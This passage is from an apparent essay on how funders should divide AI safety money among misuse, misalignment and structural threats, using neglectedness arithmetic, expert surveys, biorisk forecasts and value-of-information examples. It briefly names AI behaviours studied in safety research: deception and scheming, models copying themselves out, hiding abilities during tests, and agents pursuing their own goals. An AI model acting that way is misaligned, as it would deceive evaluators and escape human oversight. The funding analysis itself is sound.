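| Neglectedness: % that one unit adds to existing work | 0.1 | 10 | 2 |
| Product: deaths averted by one unit | 3,200 | 6,000 | 150 |

Neglectedness matters because people tend to do the best projects first. A common assumption is that each 1% increase in work removes the same amount of loss, however much work there already is. The value of an extra unit of work is then inversely proportional to the total. For misuse, an extra unit prevents 60,000 ÷ R expected deaths, where R is the number of units already at work. That is 6,000 deaths at ten units and 3,200 at about nineteen, where the value of an extra unit is the same as for misalignment.

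The best way to divide the money therefore depends on the budget. A donor who can pay for five units should spend them all on misuse. A foundation that can pay for 100 should give about 10 to misuse and 90 to misalignment, and one that can pay for 1,000 should give 27 to misuse and 973 to misalignment. The larger the budget, the more closely the allocation follows the ranking by size.

The three factors cancel when each has the right units, but people often score them from 1 to 10 and add or multiply the scores, which brings back the problems of the risk matrix. The factors are also hard to judge separately. Someone who judges whether another $10 million would produce progress will already be considering how many researchers work on the problem, so a separate score for neglectedness counts the same fact twice.

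A field can also be empty because informed people have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. Even a promising empty field may lack trained staff, data and agreed methods, so its fifth project may achieve more than its first. Assuming that returns always diminish would overstate the value of early projects in such a field and understate the value of later ones.

Scoring each threat separately also fails to account for work that affects several of them. The structural threat ranks last in the table because its score includes only structural harm. In the earlier calculation, ending the race between developers averted about 16 million expected deaths, nearly all from misalignment. If a unit of work removed 1% of the race's effect, it would avert about 160,000 expected deaths, nearly 27 times as many as a unit of work on misuse. A funder should therefore estimate a project's effect on every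 threat and add up the results.

### Two surveys of research priorities

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, of whom 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. For importance, people said how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. For tractability, they said how far they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings, so the maximum score was 25. These areas come from the top, middle and bottom of the list:

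| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 |
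| Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| Optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The general pattern, with practical testing and monitoring near the top and learning theory at the bottom, is more reliable than the exact order. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, the area would have dropped to sixth. Detecting hidden abilities in AI systems, which ranked sixth, had 16 raters who agreed closely, so its score of 18.59 is more reliable.

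The definitions also favour some kinds of work. Because the threshold for severe harm was 100 deaths, preventing a serious accident and preventing extinction could both score 5. The $10 million limit counted against security engineering, which often needs larger projects. People rated access control at 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and a funder with $100 million might rate it differently.

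O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and excluded 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings for importance or tractability. Those 29 included every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, such as methods for reducing the concentration of power. The survey therefore provides little guidance on structural threats, and the missing scores don't mean the experts thought the work unimportant.

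In July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, published a ranking of 68 projects that did include policy. Fourteen people at a workshop rated the importance of each project, seven other experts rated the effort it would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts they could find. The team then calculated

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

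The importance ratings ran from 1 to 5, but the team converted them to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide. As a result, a project that half the raters score 5 and half score 3 gets 50.5, while one that everyone scores 4 gets 10, although both average 4 on the original scale. The converted scale is better than the 2025 survey's at representing projects that matter far more than others, but it gives a few enthusiastic raters a lot of influence.

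The two resulting rankings differ sharply:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing, which protects models while they run | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies' security | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Public hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

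The resource hub is the most cost-effective option because it is cheap and few people are building one. Confidential computing is about five times as important but roughly a hundred times less cost-effective. Someone with a small budget and someone choosing a ten-year government programme could reasonably choose options from opposite ends of this table.

The formula divides credit equally among efforts, so a project with four existing efforts scores a fifth of what it would with none, whether those efforts are small teams or large companies. A funder needs to know how much a fifth effort would add, which could be almost nothing if the first four are nearly finished. The count of existing efforts also misses secret and commercial work.

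Only the auditing protocols were in the top ten by both scores. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security audits, and they disclosed that the company could profit from the recommendations. That doesn't invalidate the result, because the workshop participants supplied the ratings and RAND arranged independent review. But the paper gives scores for only 20 of the 68 projects, so readers can't check how the other 48 compared.

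Both studies rank work rather than threats, so a high score for biological testing does not mean that pathogens are more dangerous than misaligned AI. The same project can also reduce several threats. Monitoring AI agents, for example, could catch an agent that pursues its own goal or one that a criminal has hijacked. Both studies find that confidential computing is important but difficult, which is useful to funders whichever threat they fear most.

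### Estimating what safeguards achieve

Neither survey estimated how much harm a project would prevent. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, came closer by asking people for probabilities with and without specific safeguards. Their panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The question was how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median answers were:

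| Condition | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* combined restrictions on AI with controls on suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA. Developers would keep the most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. The law would require suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

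The safeguards lower the probability by 0.85 percentage points, which is 68% of the total risk and 89% of the increase due to AI. With at least 100,000 deaths per epidemic, they avert at least 850 expected deaths a year. A funder usually cannot buy the safeguards directly and can only raise the chance that companies and governments adopt them. Suppose a $2 million campaign raises that chance by 5 percentage points for one year. If AI has reached the capability in question, the campaign averts about 43 expected deaths, at roughly $47,000 each.

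The same design could help estimate what other work achieves. The organiser names the event, the year and the measure, and each expert gives a probability with and without the measure. A question about misalignment might specify that every leading developer lets an outside body monitor the AI agents it uses internally, whereas Saeri and colleagues left the mitigations open. A separate panel could then estimate the measure's cost and its chance of adoption.

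Conditional forecasts still need checking. Most participants expected AI to reach the virology threshold after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists by April 2025. The forecasts implied that the annual risk would then be about 1.5%. Yet when Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters about a similar event for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The panels had different members, and some of the later forecasters may not have known about the o3 result. People may also overestimate how much a test result will change their minds.

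### What is it worth to learn more first?

A funder can also spend money on finding out which threat deserves the rest. If the three futures in the previous section's regret table are equally likely, the best choice without further information is the mix, which averts an average of (35 + 40 + 25) ÷ 3 = 33.3 points of harm. A funder who knew the future in advance would choose whichever of misuse safeguards, alignment research or institutional work averted the most harm in it, and would avert (50 + 60 + 40) ÷ 3 = 50 points on average. Perfect knowledge is worth the difference, 50 − 33.3 = 16.7 points. If results are proportional to spending, the funder could spend up to a third of the budget on getting that knowledge and still avert at least as much harm on average as the mix.

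Real evidence is worth much less. Suppose a study points to the right future 70% of the time and to each of the other two 15% of the time. A funder who follows it averts 38 points on average, so the study is worth 4.7 points. A study that is right 50% of the time is better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time, but it is worth nothing because the mix would still be the best choice whatever the study found.

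Waiting for evidence can also make funding less effective. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. In the example, even perfect knowledge would not justify a delay that made the whole budget a third less effective. While the research is under way, a funder can reduce this loss by paying for projects that are good in every future.

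The trial that Parry and colleagues asked about shows the value of one real study. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with internet access only, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who could also use AI models from mid-2025, a difference that was not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected 12% without AI and 27% with it.

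After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of forecasts also narrowed, but the trial may not be the only reason, because people had seen one another's answers too. The forecasts included accidental releases, many of which would have nothing to do with AI.

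The forecasters had also said that their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so a repeat could be more useful than the original. It would matter most to a funder who would expand misuse safeguards at 0.7% but not at 0.2%.

### Evidence that could separate the threats

A finding helps to choose between threats only if it is much more likely in one future than in the others. Suppose researchers find that an AI system hides its abilities during a test, and that the chance of finding this is 80% in the misalignment future and 40% in each of the other two. The probability of the misalignment future then rises from one third to 50%. The mix is still the better choice, because alignment research becomes better only at about 53%. If the finding were three times as likely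 in the misalignment future as in each of the others, the probability would rise to 60% and the choice would change.

By this standard, another demonstration that AI can behave badly under pressure may be less useful than a test of whether the behaviour persists after retraining, or whether developers catch it when they don't know what to look for. One respondent in the 2025 survey thought researchers could probably detect abilities they already suspected, but would have much more trouble detecting unexpected ones. For misuse, a trial with current models and harmless materials would help most. For structural threats, researchers could check whether companies that face strong competition shorten their safety testing more than similar companies that don't.

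Research on dangers can also increase them. Another respondent worried that learning to forecast the abilities of larger models would help developers build those models faster. The funder should subtract that harm from the value of the information.

People who disagree about the probabilities will also value information differently, but the difference may be small. If the misuse and structural futures in the regret table stay equally likely, someone who gives the misalignment future a 10% chance values perfect knowledge at 15.5 points, and someone who gives it a 50% chance values that knowledge at 17.5. Both should be willing to pay for good evidence. Someone who gives the misalignment future a 90% chance values perfect knowledge at only 3.8 points, because learning the truth would probably not change their choice. A funder who rejects all probabilities can still value perfect knowledge,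 because it would reduce the largest regret from 20 points under the mix to zero.

Before paying for a study, the funder should ask each side to write down which programme it would choose given each possible result. If no result would change either side's choice, the study has no value for this decision.

### How money and staff are divided

No published figures appear to reliably divide AI safety money or staff among misuse, misalignment and structural threats. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, separates AI from biosecurity, but these categories only partly match the classes of threat, because AI security work can prevent misuse and biosecurity work also protects against natural diseases. It committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $65 million in 2025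 to more than $150 million by September 2026.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose estimated giving totals about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Some money is counted twice because some funders give through others, and several of the 2026 figures are targets. The OpenAI Foundation, with an estimated $250 million, had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, so one organisation's priorities largely determine which work is neglected.

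Other sources divide the money by subject. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that 86% of the roughly $34 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of individual grants, lists $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance in 2023. Its author collected the records unevenly, and both technical and governance work can address any of the three threats.

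Staff numbers have the same limitation. In 2025, roughly 600 people did technical work at organisations that specialise in AI safety, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These figures leave out many academics and people whose employers don't describe their work as AI safety.

The rapid growth also makes older judgements of neglectedness unreliable. If the work on a threat triples and returns diminish as in the example, another unit of work averts only a third as much harm. But funding can triple without the work tripling. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its growth, and reports having more promising projects than people to work on them. Then training a good grantmaker or researcher may achieve more than another million dollars. A funder who can't get a reliable breakdown by threat can still ask what each project would do without the grant, and whom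 it would hire with the money.

### Specialising or spreading the work

An organisation does not have to follow the whole field's ranking. Suppose an AI company's safety team can produce 12 units of alignment research a year or 6 units of institutional work, and a policy institute can produce 2 units of alignment research or 4 of institutional work. The company is better at both. If both split their time equally, they produce a total of 7 units of alignment research and 5 of institutional work. If the institute does only institutional work and the company spends five sixths of its time on alignment, the total is 10 units of alignment research and 5 of institutional work. The institute has a comparative advantage in institutional work because it gives up less alignment research than the company does for each unit of institutional work.

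A good argument for Google DeepMind's 2025 decision to concentrate its technical plan on misuse and misalignment is that the company can change how it trains and releases its own models, which outsiders cannot do. The same reasoning applies to individuals, so a virologist need not retrain in machine learning just because misalignment ranks first.

Specialisation leaves gaps if everyone assumes someone else is covering the rest. AI companies could all leave structural threats to governments, which may lack the staff or the information to deal with them. A company could still share information that only it has, such as records of how competition affected its release dates, and leave the policy work to others.

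A large funder can use worldview diversification instead of backing one view of the threats. It divides the budget among several sets of beliefs and spends each share on what looks best according to that set. Suppose the funder has 20 units to spend, returns diminish as before, and the two worldviews are those of the sceptic, who puts misalignment at 0.01%, and the most worried party, who puts it at 10%. The sceptic would spend everything on misuse, and the worried party would spend everything on misalignment.

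| Who decides | Deaths averted, by the sceptic's estimate | Deaths averted, by the worried party's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| Worried party | 160 | 158,000 |
| Each spends half | 42,000 | 121,000 |

If each party controls half the money, the sceptic gets 63% of the best possible result by their own estimate, and the worried party gets 76% by theirs. If the worried party controlled everything, the sceptic would regard almost all the money as wasted. Someone who averaged the two probabilities would give about 5 units to misuse and 15 to misalignment, but would expect that to avert only about 3% more deaths than the equal split.

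Setting the shares still requires judgement. If three versions of the worried view were counted as separate worldviews, equal shares would give them 75% of the budget. Equal shares are also hard to defend if one view has far better evidence or few good projects left. The funder should set the shares before choosing grants, but allow money to move if one side runs out of good projects.

Coefficient Giving does something similar with forecasts of AI progress. Most of its AI teams cover themes and hedge across possible dates for transformative AI, while one team plans for its arrival within a few years. A funder could do the same for classes of threat and still let each organisation it supports specialise. It would then need to check the combined list of projects for threats that every organisation had left to the others, which it can't do from the funding figures now available.
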